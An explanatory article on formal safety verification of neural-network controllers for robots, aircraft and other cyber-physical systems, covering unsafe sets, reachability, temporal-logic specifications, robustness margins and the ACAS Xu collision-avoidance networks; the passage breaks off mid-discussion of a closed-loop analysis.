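# Unsafe sets and formal specifications in the safety verification of learned controllers

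## What does it mean to prove that a machine with a learned controller is safe?

Safety verification, a field between computer science and control engineering, aims to prove mathematically that a machine will never enter a state its designers have ruled out. It deals with cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, robots and insulin pumps, in which software senses and controls a physical process. In many of these systems, part of the software is now a learned component, usually a neural network, which engineers train rather than write by hand. A proof about such a machine needs a model of how the machine moves and a formal specification of what it must not do. The specification is usually an unsafe set, the collection of all states the machine must stay out of.

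### A robot and its network

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the results of an annual competition between verification tools, describe a robot that has to cross a flat floor to a goal region without touching an obstacle. Four numbers fix its condition at any moment: the position coordinates x and y, the heading θ and the speed v. This list of numbers is the state. The physical process under control is the plant, and for the robot its equations of motion are

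dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = u₁,  dv/dt = u₂.

The control inputs u₁ (turning) and u₂ (acceleration) each lie between −1 and 1. The controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Every 0.2 s it receives the state and outputs new values for u₁ and u₂, which the robot holds until the next update. These values change the state, which is then the network's next input, so the network and plant form a closed loop. The state's path over time is called a trajectory.

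The robot starts at rest with heading zero and with x and y each between 2.9 and 3.1. The obstacle fills the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates. After 6 s the robot must be in the goal square, from −0.5 to 0.5 in both coordinates. A straight line from start to goal passes through the middle of the obstacle, so the network has to steer around it, and it has 30 decisions to do it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that in a loop like this, with no randomness, the initial state determines the whole trajectory, including every control input. If the model also contains a disturbance, such as a small bounded error in the acceleration, each initial state leads to a set of possible trajectories.

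An engineer who writes a control law by hand can build a safety argument into it. For example, the rule might be to brake whenever the distance to the obstacle falls below the braking distance, and the engineer can then show that this prevents a collision. Nobody made such an argument for the robot's network. Training set its roughly 4,600 weights, and no particular group of them amounts to an instruction to go round the obstacle. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) notes that engineers train networks on a finite amount of data, expect them to generalise to new inputs, and mostly treat them as black boxes because they lack efficient ways to analyse them. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) adds that learned controllers often fail in situations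 unlike their training data and can react badly to small adversarial changes in their inputs. Engineers therefore have to make the safety argument after training, by analysing the finished network.

The difficulty of that analysis depends partly on how the network was trained. The competition supplies two networks of the same size for the robot, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved both safe. The proof took 412 s for the first network and 2.3 s for the second.

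### The safety claim

Write I for the initial set (the states from which the machine may start), U for the unsafe set, T for the horizon (the length of time that the claim covers) and s(t; s₀) for the state at time t of the trajectory that began in s₀. The claim is then:

for every s₀ in I and every t from 0 to T, s(t; s₀) is not in U.

This means that wherever in the initial set I the machine starts, it is never in a forbidden state, one in the set U, up to the horizon T. For the robot, I is the small square of resting positions around (3, 3), T is 6 s, and U contains every state with x and y both between 1 and 2, whatever the heading and speed. If the obstacle moved, U would depend on time and be written U(t).

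Most specifications also require the machine to reach a goal. A reach-avoid specification requires every trajectory to reach a goal set and stay out of U. Papers define reaching differently. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires the trajectory from each start to enter the goal set at some step within the horizon, so trajectories from different starts may arrive at different times. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) more strictly requires all trajectories to be in the goal set at the final step, as the robot's task also does.

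Avoiding U is a safety property in the sense that Leslie Lamport introduced to computer science in 1977. A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing the machine does later can undo it. A robot that touches the obstacle after 2.4 s has failed, even if it later parks in the goal. A liveness property requires that something good happen eventually, and no finite stretch of behaviour can refute it, since a robot that has wandered for an hour may still arrive. But a requirement with a deadline, such as "be in the goal at 6 s", is also a safety property, because a robot outside the goal at that moment has definitely failed. One computation of where the robot can be will therefore settle both halves of the specification. Liveness without a deadline needs another style of proof, typically one based on a quantity that keeps falling until the robot reaches the goal.

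### Reachable sets

The safety claim covers infinitely many trajectories, so verification methods treat them together. The forward reachable set at time t contains every state the machine can be in at time t after starting in I. The safety claim holds exactly when this set does not intersect U at any time up to the horizon.

One can also work backward from U. The backward reachable set contains all states from which the machine, under the given controller, enters U within the horizon. The claim holds exactly when this set contains no state of I. According to Manganaris and colleagues, a forward computation suits a system with a known worst-case initial set, while a backward computation maps the states from which safety is guaranteed and those from which it is not.

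Tools can rarely compute either set exactly. Chen and Sankaranarayanan recall that whether any trajectory from I reaches U is undecidable for all but the simplest classes of systems that combine continuous motion with switching. It is undecidable even with three state variables that each change at a constant rate between switches. With nonlinear motion, it is undecidable even without switching. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and is usually larger. If the larger set misses U, so does the true one, which completes the proof. If the larger set overlaps U, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the machine can never reach.

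The excess also tends to grow, because a tool that works step by step encloses the states at one step and starts the next step from that enclosure, including its excess. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) tests this on a rover with a round obstacle in its path, comparing backward reachable sets from NNV, a step-by-step tool, with those from a method that solves a partial differential equation for the set. NNV's set grew larger relative to the other as the horizon lengthened.

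### Three verdicts

A verifier can return one of three answers. "Verified" means it has found a proof of the claim. "Falsified" means it has found a counterexample, a starting state in I whose trajectory breaks the specification. "Inconclusive", or "unknown", means it has found neither. In the 2026 competition, CORA attempted 23 instances and returned 14 verified, 7 falsified and 2 unknown.

A collision found in simulation might not be a real counterexample, because the simulated trajectory contains numerical error. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA first simulates random runs and, if one violates the specification, recomputes that run with guaranteed enclosures before reporting a falsification.

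In one of the two problems for which CORA returned "unknown", a docking spacecraft must stay below a distance-dependent speed limit for 40 s. The simulated trajectories looked stable, but the computed reachable set grew so large over time that the tool could conclude nothing, even though the spacecraft may well be safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe an automated insulin pump with two settings of its control algorithm. For one setting, the analysis proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl over 24 hours. For the other, it cannot prove the bound, so it remains unknown whether the patient's glucose would ever exceed it.

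A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false claim, and complete if it settles every claim one way or the other. Nobody in the field gives up soundness, since without it "verified" would mean little. Completeness is a matter of degree and of computing time. Tools usually increase it through branch-and-bound. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces, on which the bounds are tighter, and continues until it has verified every piece or found a counterexample. This can restore completeness for a network on its own. CLIPPER, a closed-loop tool that Akinwande and colleagues built on the same principle, certified six of the eight competition specifications that hold in their discrete-time version and was inconclusive on the other two. The general problem is undecidable, so no tool that is sound and complete for all closed-loop systems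 can also be sure to finish.

### Why testing does not settle the claim

Running the robot, or a simulation of it, from many starting points and watching for collisions takes much less work than proving safety. But each run examines only one point of the initial set. Ten thousand starts on a regular grid would lie about 0.002 apart in each direction, and the test would miss every start between them. Testing supports a statement about probability. If the dangerous starts make up a fraction p of the initial set, then N independent random runs miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a hundred million, even a hundred million runs miss them all about 37 percent of the time.

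Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with four modes of operation from 5,000 random starts, and only 6 of the trajectories entered one particular mode. If the unsafe behaviour had been confined to that mode, 500 random runs would probably have missed it. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations did not expose a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

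Falsification tools improve on random sampling by measuring how close each trajectory comes to U and using optimisation to bring the next one closer. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, these tools have had more success in industry than verification has, and Manganaris and colleagues note that they need fewer assumptions about the system and the controller. But a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the system is safe. A proof based on simulations also needs a bound on how far neighbouring cases can differ from the simulated ones. Tran and Xiang describe such a method for networks. It covers the input set with small cells, simulates one point in each, and bounds how far the outputs can deviate within the cell. The union of the results over-approximates the set of possible outputs, so a finite number of simulations is enough to account for every input in the set.

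### What the proof takes as given

A safety proof holds only for the plant equations, initial set, time horizon and unsafe set used in it. If the controller uses sensors, the proof also depends on a perception model, which is a mathematical description of the sensors' output in each state.

Changing only the plant equations can change whether a system is proved safe. VerticalCAS, another system in the competition, uses neural networks to advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend, so that the aircraft keeps clear of an intruder. The pilot's response is part of the plant. For one initial vertical speed (−22.5 ft/s), CORA verified the system assuming that the pilot always picks the middle permitted acceleration. With the same networks and unsafe set, it found a violation when the pilot picks the worst one.

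A safety proof also depends on how the model treats time. In a benchmark with a cart on a spring, CORA proved for two networks that the cart reaches a target region within 5 s. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous equations with ten discrete steps and, based on sampled trajectories, list the same two specifications among those that do not hold. They warn that the closed loop behaves differently after such a replacement. A discrete-time proof that a robot avoids an obstacle also covers only the instants at each step, so a fast robot could cut across a corner of the obstacle between steps. Most models also leave out the time the network needs to compute its output.

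The initial set is often narrower than it looks. The robot's initial set contains only states in which heading and speed are both exactly zero, so the theorem does not cover a robot that starts one degree off. For a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 percent of the original volume.

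A finite horizon is easier to defend. Chen and Sankaranarayanan observe that many failures would appear within a known time if they occurred at all, and that a model with uncertain, drifting parameters may not stay valid forever. Still, the robot's proof ends at 6 s, so a collision at 7 s would not contradict it.

Verifying the robot requires no perception model, because its network receives the true state. If the network received camera images instead, the proof would need a mathematical description of which images can arise in which states. Chen and Sankaranarayanan call this a hard modelling challenge.

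The unsafe set is an assumption of the proof. Someone specified that the obstacle extends from 1 to 2. If the real obstacle extends to 2.1, the proof is still correct, but the robot may hit the obstacle.

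## How is an obstacle turned into an unsafe set?

The robot's obstacle is a square on the floor, but a verifier compares sets of states, and the robot's state includes heading and speed as well as position. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to turn the square into a condition on the state variables. They must also choose what size to assume for the robot, how the obstacle moves and at which instants the condition applies, and each choice changes what a proof establishes.

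### From a square on the floor to a set of states

In set notation, the unsafe set that Sasaki and colleagues give for the robot is

U = {(x, y, θ, v) : 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2}.

Heading and speed are free because a robot at (1.5, 1.5) has hit the obstacle whichever way it faces and however fast it moves. If the engineer had limited v to between 0 and 1, a robot driving through the middle of the obstacle at speed 1.2 would be outside U, and a verifier could correctly prove it "safe". Freeing a variable can only make U larger, so it is the cautious choice when the engineer is unsure whether the variable matters.

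The goal square also leaves heading and speed free, but this loosens the requirement instead of tightening it. A robot that drives through the goal at full speed at 6 s has completed the task. If the designers wanted it to park there, they would have to bound the speed as well.

Some unsafe sets bound every variable. In the competition's attitude-control benchmark, a network steers a rotating rigid body with six state variables, and the unsafe set bounds each variable to an interval 0.1 or 0.2 wide. A state is unsafe only if all six values lie in their intervals, so proving safety only requires showing that at every moment at least one variable is outside its interval. It need not be the same variable throughout.

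### Giving the robot a size

The coordinates x and y locate a single point. If the robot is a disc of radius 0.2 centred at (x, y), it touches the obstacle as soon as its centre comes within 0.2 of the square. The simplest way to account for this is to keep treating the robot as a point and enlarge the obstacle. The new forbidden region consists of every point a + b, where a is in the square and b is in a disc of radius 0.2 around the origin. This region is called the Minkowski sum of the two shapes.

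For the unit square the result has straight sides and rounded corners. Its area is the area of the square, plus four strips of 1 by 0.2 along the sides, plus four quarter-discs at the corners:

1 + 4 × 0.2 + π × 0.2² ≈ 1.926.

Most verification tools have difficulty with rounded corners, so an engineer might replace the region with the smallest box that contains it, from 0.8 to 2.2 in both coordinates, with area 1.4² = 1.96. The replacement is sound, because a robot that stays out of the box also stays out of the smaller region inside it. However, the box causes a few false alarms at the corners. A robot whose centre passes diagonally outside a corner of the obstacle at a distance of 0.25 clears the obstacle by 0.05, yet its centre is inside the box. Cutting each corner of the box with a 45-degree line that touches the arc gives an octagon with area 1.933, which removes four fifths of the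 area that the box added to the region.

If the robot is not round, the cross-section of the exact unsafe set varies with the heading θ. For example, a robot 0.6 long and 0.2 wide touches a wall when its center is 0.3 away if it faces the wall, and 0.1 away if it drives alongside. An engineer can avoid this dependence on θ by covering the robot with a disc of radius 0.32, but this rules out narrow passages that the robot could drive through lengthwise.

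The competition proofs for the robot use the original square as the unsafe set, so they apply only to a robot modelled as a point. A disc of radius 0.2 would hit the obstacle if its centre passed 0.1 away, even though a point on the same path would be safe.

### Unsafe sets that are not places

Many things that a machine must avoid have no fixed location. Aviation authorities count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) when two aircraft come closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. It can happen anywhere in the sky, so the natural coordinates are relative ones. Writing r for the horizontal distance between the aircraft and h for the altitude of the intruder relative to one's own aircraft, the unsafe set is

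U = {r < 500 ft and −100 ft < h < 100 ft}.

In these coordinates the NMAC zone is a flat cylinder, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall, that travels with the aircraft. Two positions in space take six numbers to describe, but the zone depends only on the difference between the positions.

VerticalCAS, the advisory system from the previous section, replaces horizontal distance with a time τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Sasaki and colleagues define the NMAC zone by both horizontal and vertical distance, but their formula only requires the relative altitude h to be above 100 or below −100 ft at each of the first ten seconds. Since τ starts at 25 and falls by one each second, the aircraft are still 15 s from losing horizontal separation at the last check. An aircraft therefore breaks the specification if it comes within 100 ft of the intruder's altitude at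 the second check, when τ is still 23 s, yet it could pass all ten checks and end up in an NMAC later.

For one of the four starting speeds, no controller could meet the formula. The aircraft descends at 28.5 ft/s towards an intruder 129 to 133 ft below it. Even if the pilot pulls up at once with the strongest acceleration the benchmark allows, a third of gravity, the aircraft loses about 35.5 ft of altitude in the first two seconds. The vertical gap is then at most 97.5 ft. Three tools correctly reported a violation for this speed, but the violation can't be used to judge the quality of the networks.

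The cruise-control benchmark has a different mismatch. A car with a neural network controller follows a lead car, which suddenly brakes. Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim as checking whether there is a collision in the next 5 s. The formula, however, requires the gap to stay at or above a safe distance that grows with the follower's speed, so the unsafe set is

U = {gap < 10 + 1.4 × v}, where v is the follower's speed.

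At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 m and v is about 30 m/s, so the required gap is about 52 m. At this speed, a follower 50 m behind the lead car is already in U. Since a collision means a gap of zero, a proof of the formula also rules out a collision, as long as the car is not reversing. A counterexample to the formula would not demonstrate a collision. All four tools in the competition verified the formula, so the extra strictness did no harm here.

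Speed also appears in the rule for the docking spacecraft. Its position relative to the target is (p, q), and its speed must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × √(p² + q²).

The speed limit is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises by about 0.2 m/s for every 100 m of distance. The rule forbids being close to the target and moving fast at the same time. It does not forbid any position by itself, since banning positions near the target would make docking impossible.

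This benchmark is hard to prove, probably because the spacecraft can start just below the speed limit. It may start with p and q as small as 70 m and with up to 0.28 m/s in each direction, for a total speed of 0.396 m/s. The limit at that distance is 0.403 m/s, so a verifier's enclosure overlaps U if it overstates each velocity component by little more than 0.005 m/s. JuliaReach, one of the competing tools, could not prove the property for the full initial set but succeeded after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

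### Obstacles that move

The safety claim for a moving obstacle compares the state at each time t with the unsafe set at the same time, U(t). If the robot's square obstacle slides in the x direction at 0.5 units per second, then

U(t) = {1 + 0.5t ≤ x ≤ 2 + 0.5t and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2}.

One could forbid every place the obstacle occupies during the 6 s. This is sound, but it turns a unit square into a strip four units long and forbids the robot to pass behind the obstacle after it has moved on. Adding time as a state variable, with the equation dt/dt = 1, is less restrictive. The moving square then becomes a fixed, slanted solid in a space with one more dimension, so a method for fixed unsafe sets applies.

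The cruise-control benchmark models the obstacle as part of the plant. The lead car's position, speed and acceleration are three of the six state variables, and the unsafe set is a fixed condition on the gap. This works well when the obstacle obeys known equations. If the designers know only bounds on its motion, U(t) has to contain every place the obstacle could be, so it grows over time. For example, if the speed is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of exactly 0.5, the forbidden interval of x widens from 1 at the start to 2.2 after 6 s. A later section covers the harder problem of predicting road users whose intentions are unknown.

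An unsafe set can also change with time when no obstacle moves. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum's angle must lie between 0 and 1 rad from 0.5 s to 1 s. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 rad, so nearly every initial state is outside the permitted range. The unsafe set U(t) is empty for the first half-second, which gives the controller time to bring the pendulum up into this range.

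### What a check at sampled times can miss

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines avoidance in discrete time. The reachable set must not intersect the set of states to avoid at any time step up to the horizon. The definition places no condition on what happens between steps.

A robot moving at 5 m/s with steps of 0.2 s covers 1 m per step. If it starts at 0 and is checked at each step, the checks occur at 1 m, 2 m, 3 m and so on. A wall from 2.4 m to 2.7 m lies between two checks, so the robot drives through it without being in an unsafe state at any step. If a wall of the same thickness stood at a random position along the path, the checks would miss it 70 percent of the time.

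Enlarging the obstacle also solves this problem. The robot travels at most 1 m between two checks, so every point of its path is within 0.5 m of one of the two checked positions. If the engineer adds 0.5 m to each side of the wall and all checked positions are outside the thicker wall, the whole path misses the real one. The 0.3 m wall becomes 1.3 m thick, so the robot cannot cross it in a single 1 m step. The correction is small for slow machines and large obstacles. The altitude band in VerticalCAS is 200 ft high and the aircraft climbs or descends at some tens of feet per second, so checking once a second cannot miss a complete crossing, although it can miss a brief entry at the edge.

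The other remedy is to compute a set that encloses the motion over the whole interval between two steps. Most tools for continuous-time systems do this, as described in the section on reachability. Sasaki and colleagues state several specifications in both continuous and discrete time. For example, the pendulum has to meet its condition at every instant from 0.5 s to 1 s in the continuous version, but only at the eleven steps from 10 to 20 in the discrete one.

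### Writing the whole task as a formula

An unsafe set covers what the machine must never do. Real tasks usually also involve goals, deadlines and an order of events, and engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds words for time to ordinary logic. Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic into computer science in 1977. It has the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", and applies them to basic statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in the conference room". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must visit two offices repeatedly, go to the break room at some point, and never be in the conference room while the room is in use. The last requirement makes the conference room an unsafe set only while it is in use.

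Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, use such formulas for aerial vehicles that switch between several trained networks. They write a typical reach-avoid task as "eventually in region 1, and not in region 2 until in region 1". This formula no longer forbids region 2 once the vehicle has reached region 1. The robot's task is stricter because it requires avoiding the obstacle for the full 6 s, even if the robot reaches its goal early.

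Another of their examples asks for visits to four regions in any order, except that the vehicle must stay out of region 4 until it has been in region 1. Whether region 4 is unsafe therefore depends on where the vehicle has already been. Their method translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose nodes record how much of the task is complete. Each move from one node to the next is a reach-avoid problem with a fixed goal and a fixed set to avoid. A reachability tool can then solve these problems one at a time.

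Linear temporal logic describes discrete steps with basic statements that are either true or false, but machines move in continuous time and have real-valued states. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced a logic for this setting, now known as signal temporal logic. Its basic statements are inequalities between real-valued quantities, and its operators carry time intervals. A later paper by Maler and Nickovic gives an example from electronics in which a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, within 600 time units of a trigger, must fall below 1 and stay there for at least 300 time units.

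The robot's task in this logic is

always, for 0 ≤ t ≤ 6: not (1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2)

and, at t = 6: (−0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5).

The first line is the unsafe set and the second is the goal. Four inequalities define the square, so a point is outside it when x < 1, x > 2, y < 1 or y > 2.

### By how much does a trajectory succeed?

A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that misses the obstacle by a millimetre from one that misses it by a metre, though engineers care about the difference. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives an example of two signals that both meet the rule "after falling below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it easily, but a little noise is enough to make the other fail.

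The robustness of a trajectory is a number that replaces the yes-or-no answer to whether the trajectory satisfies a formula. It is positive if the formula is satisfied and negative if it is violated, and its size is the margin. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) gives the rules for signal temporal logic. For an inequality f ≥ 0, the robustness is the value of f. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

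A single trajectory illustrates the calculation. The robot starts at (3, 3) and reverses along a quarter-circle of radius 3, first to the left over the top of the obstacle and then down to (0, 0). It can do this within its limits by using a constant acceleration of −0.26 and a turning rate that rises steadily from 0 to 0.52. At each instant, the margin for avoiding the obstacle is the largest of 1 − x, x − 2, 1 − y and y − 2.

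| Time (s) | x | y | 1 − x | x − 2 | 1 − y | y − 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 2.77 | −0.85 | −0.15 | −1.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 4.24 | 0.879 | 2.121 | 0.121 | −1.121 | −1.121 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 0.66 | −1.66 | −0.39 | −0.61 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 |

The smallest margin over the whole run is 0.121, at 4.24 s, when the robot rounds the corner of the obstacle at (1, 2). At 6 s the robot is in the middle of the goal square, 0.5 from each side. The robustness of the trajectory is the smaller of 0.121 and 0.5, which is 0.121.

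The true distance between the path and the corner is 0.172. The calculation gives a smaller number because it measures the distance to each side of the square separately and takes the larger of two equal values, while the nearest point of the obstacle is the corner, which lies diagonally from the path. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the computed number never overstates the true margin, but "or" and "eventually" can make it too small. They also show that it is exact for a satisfied formula built only with "and" and "always", if each basic statement measures the distance to a whole region. An engineer who treats the area outside the obstacle as one region therefore gets 0.172.

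With a radius of 0.2, this robot would hit the obstacle, because its centre is only 0.172 from the corner. The margin is 0.172 − 0.2 = −0.028 with the exact enlarged obstacle and −0.079 with the box from 0.8 to 2.2.

Fainekos and Pappas show that if a trajectory has a positive margin, every trajectory that stays closer to it than that margin at all times satisfies the same formula. The margin is thus the radius of a tube around the first trajectory. If an engineer can show that all starting states in a small region lead to trajectories inside the tube, one simulation proves that the formula holds for the entire region.

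The same idea helps with sampled data. With samples 0.2 s apart, the smallest sampled margin in the example is 0.154, because the closest approach falls between two samples. Near the corner the robot moves at no more than 1.15 units per second, so it is never more than 0.115 units from the nearest sampled position. Since 0.154 exceeds 0.115, the robot cannot have touched the corner between samples. Fainekos and Pappas derive similar conditions for general formulas, using a bound on how far the signal can move between samples and further conditions on the sampling times.

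Robustness in this form measures only distance in the state space. Donzé and Maler point out that a signal can have a large margin even when a slight delay would make it miss a deadline. They define a second measure, which is how far events can shift in time before the formula's truth value changes. In the example, the robot has a margin of 0.5 at the deadline, but it enters the goal square at 5.67 s, so a delay of more than 0.33 s would make it reach the goal too late.

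The size of the margin also depends on how the engineer writes the inequality. The conditions x − 2 ≥ 0 and 10(x − 2) ≥ 0 are true in the same states, but the second gives a margin ten times as large. A formula that combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second takes the minimum of quantities in different units, so its result means little until the engineer scales them.

### Searching for a violation

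Falsification tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo try to minimize robustness when they choose the next starting state. If robustness is negative, the trajectory violates the formula. A true-or-false result could not guide the search, because it would be the same for every safe run.

In the quarter-circle example, one can find the worst start by hand. If the robot repeats the same control inputs from a slightly different position, its whole path shifts by the same amount. Moving the start down and to the right brings the path closer to the corner of the obstacle, so the worst point of the initial square is (3.1, 2.9), where the margin falls from 0.121 to 0.021. The margin is still positive, so these inputs are safe from every start in the square. With a neural network controller, the inputs change with the robot's position. No simple formula then gives the margin for each start, and the tool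 has to run a new simulation to compute each value.

Donzé and Maler also compute how fast the robustness changes as a system parameter changes. This sensitivity shows which way to move the initial state or the parameter to reduce the robustness. The search can still miss a violation elsewhere in the initial set, because it can settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the robustness.

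The rule for "and" also hides changes in every part except the one with the smallest margin. In the example, the total is the avoidance margin of 0.121, so a change of start that pushes the robot towards the edge of the goal square has no effect on the total until the goal margin drops from 0.5 to below 0.121. Some tools therefore combine the parts with a kind of sum, so that progress on any part changes the total.

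### Which shapes suit a verifier?

To prove safety, a verifier has to compare the unsafe set U with a whole reachable set, and the shape of U determines how hard the comparison is. The easiest shape is a half-space, which is all states on one side of a flat boundary, as in the cruise-control condition. The verifier then needs only the worst value of one linear expression over the reachable set. In the initial set, for example, the smallest gap is 90 − 11 = 79 m and the largest required gap is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.3 m, so every initial state is outside U, with a gap at least 26.7 m larger than required.

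A box, such as the robot's obstacle, is an intersection of half-spaces. If the reachable set is also a box, the two are disjoint exactly when, in at least one coordinate, their intervals do not overlap. For the robot, only x and y can separate them, because U does not restrict heading or speed. General polytopes are intersections of half-spaces in any direction. To test whether two of them intersect, the tool solves a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast algorithms.

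Curved unsafe sets are harder to check. The docking limit has the square root of a sum of squares on both sides, so a tool must bound both expressions over the reachable set, and those bounds add further over-approximation. Engineers often replace a curved set with a polytope that contains it, as with the octagon around the enlarged obstacle. Adding faces makes the polytope fit more tightly but slows each comparison.

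If there are several obstacles, U is their union. To prove avoidance, the tool has to show that the reachable set misses all of them, so a forward method compares each computed set with each obstacle. With one set per step, twenty obstacles and thirty control steps require 600 comparisons. These comparisons add little computation. Propagating sets through the network and the plant takes much more, but the method does this only once for all the obstacles. A method that works backward from U has to compute the states that lead into each obstacle, so the most demanding computation grows with the number of obstacles.

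Merging neighbouring obstacles into one convex shape reduces the number of shapes but can block a usable route. For example, two aligned unit squares with a gap of one unit between them have a total area of 2. The smallest convex shape around both is a rectangle of area 3, which covers a gap that a robot of radius 0.2 could drive through.

Unions are harder to handle when they describe where the machine is allowed to be. Suppose a robot must stay within two overlapping corridors that form an L. At the bend, the reachable set may lie within the union of the corridors but not within either one. Testing each corridor separately would then fail, so the tool has to split the reachable set and test the pieces. Treating the parts of a union separately also distorts the robustness calculation. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that is constantly 0 and must stay in the interval from −1 to 2 or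 in the interval from −2 to 1. The signal would have to move by 2 to leave the union, but the rule for "or" uses the margin for each interval separately and gives 1.

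## Is the system safe if the network passes its own specification?

To compare U with a reachable set, a verifier has to model the network and the plant together. Analysing the network alone is much easier, and many of the early proofs about neural networks established only open-loop properties, which are conditions on the inputs and outputs of one execution of the network, such as "If the intruder is close ahead, advise a turn". Staying out of U is a closed-loop property, because it concerns the trajectories of the network and plant running together. Researchers have analysed one family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems in both ways and got very different results.

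### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn an aircraft of a possible collision and advise a manoeuvre. Its designers computed the logic in advance and stored it in a large table that scores every possible advisory in every encounter. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. The table for an early prototype took more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it in less than 3 MB.

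Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe the networks. Seven quantities define an encounter:

- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the angle θ to the intruder, measured from one's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to one's own
- the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft
- the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

Each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ has its own network, which takes the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

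### Ten properties and no collision

Katz and colleagues built a tool, also called Reluplex, that searches for an input on which a ReLU network breaks a given property. If there is no such input, the property holds. They tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

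if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which the researchers tested it, in a total of about 7.8 hours.

The property includes neither the NMAC zone, the region within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of the aircraft, nor a model of how the aircraft move. In the states the property covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude (τ = 0), they will be within 500 ft of each other in at most about 0.7 s. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 12 ft sideways in that time, so an NMAC is unavoidable whatever the network advises. If τ is 5 s or more, the aircraft will have passed each other before they lose vertical separation, so the advisory makes no difference in that case either.

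Property 5 requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. It applies to the network for τ = 0 and to distances between 250 and 400 ft, so every state it covers is already inside the NMAC zone. Like the other eight properties, it specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the scores, without referring to the zone.

A network that fails such a property may be harmless. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 failed Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

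*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls these properties "only sanity checks". They are useful for that purpose. For example, one network's failure on property 8 confirmed that it disagreed with the original table, and its developers planned to retrain it. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the system avoids collisions, and they named such a proof as a topic for future work.

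### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property for the same 45 networks. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed between 0 and 1,200 ft/s. The aircraft using the system flies at a constant speed between 100 and 1,200 ft/s, has perfect sensors, and carries out each advisory immediately and exactly. A real system would also have to handle manoeuvring intruders, noisy sensors and slow pilots, but it should at least be safe without them.

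Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, which is outside the system's operating range. A state is unsafe if ρ is below 500 ft and τ is zero.

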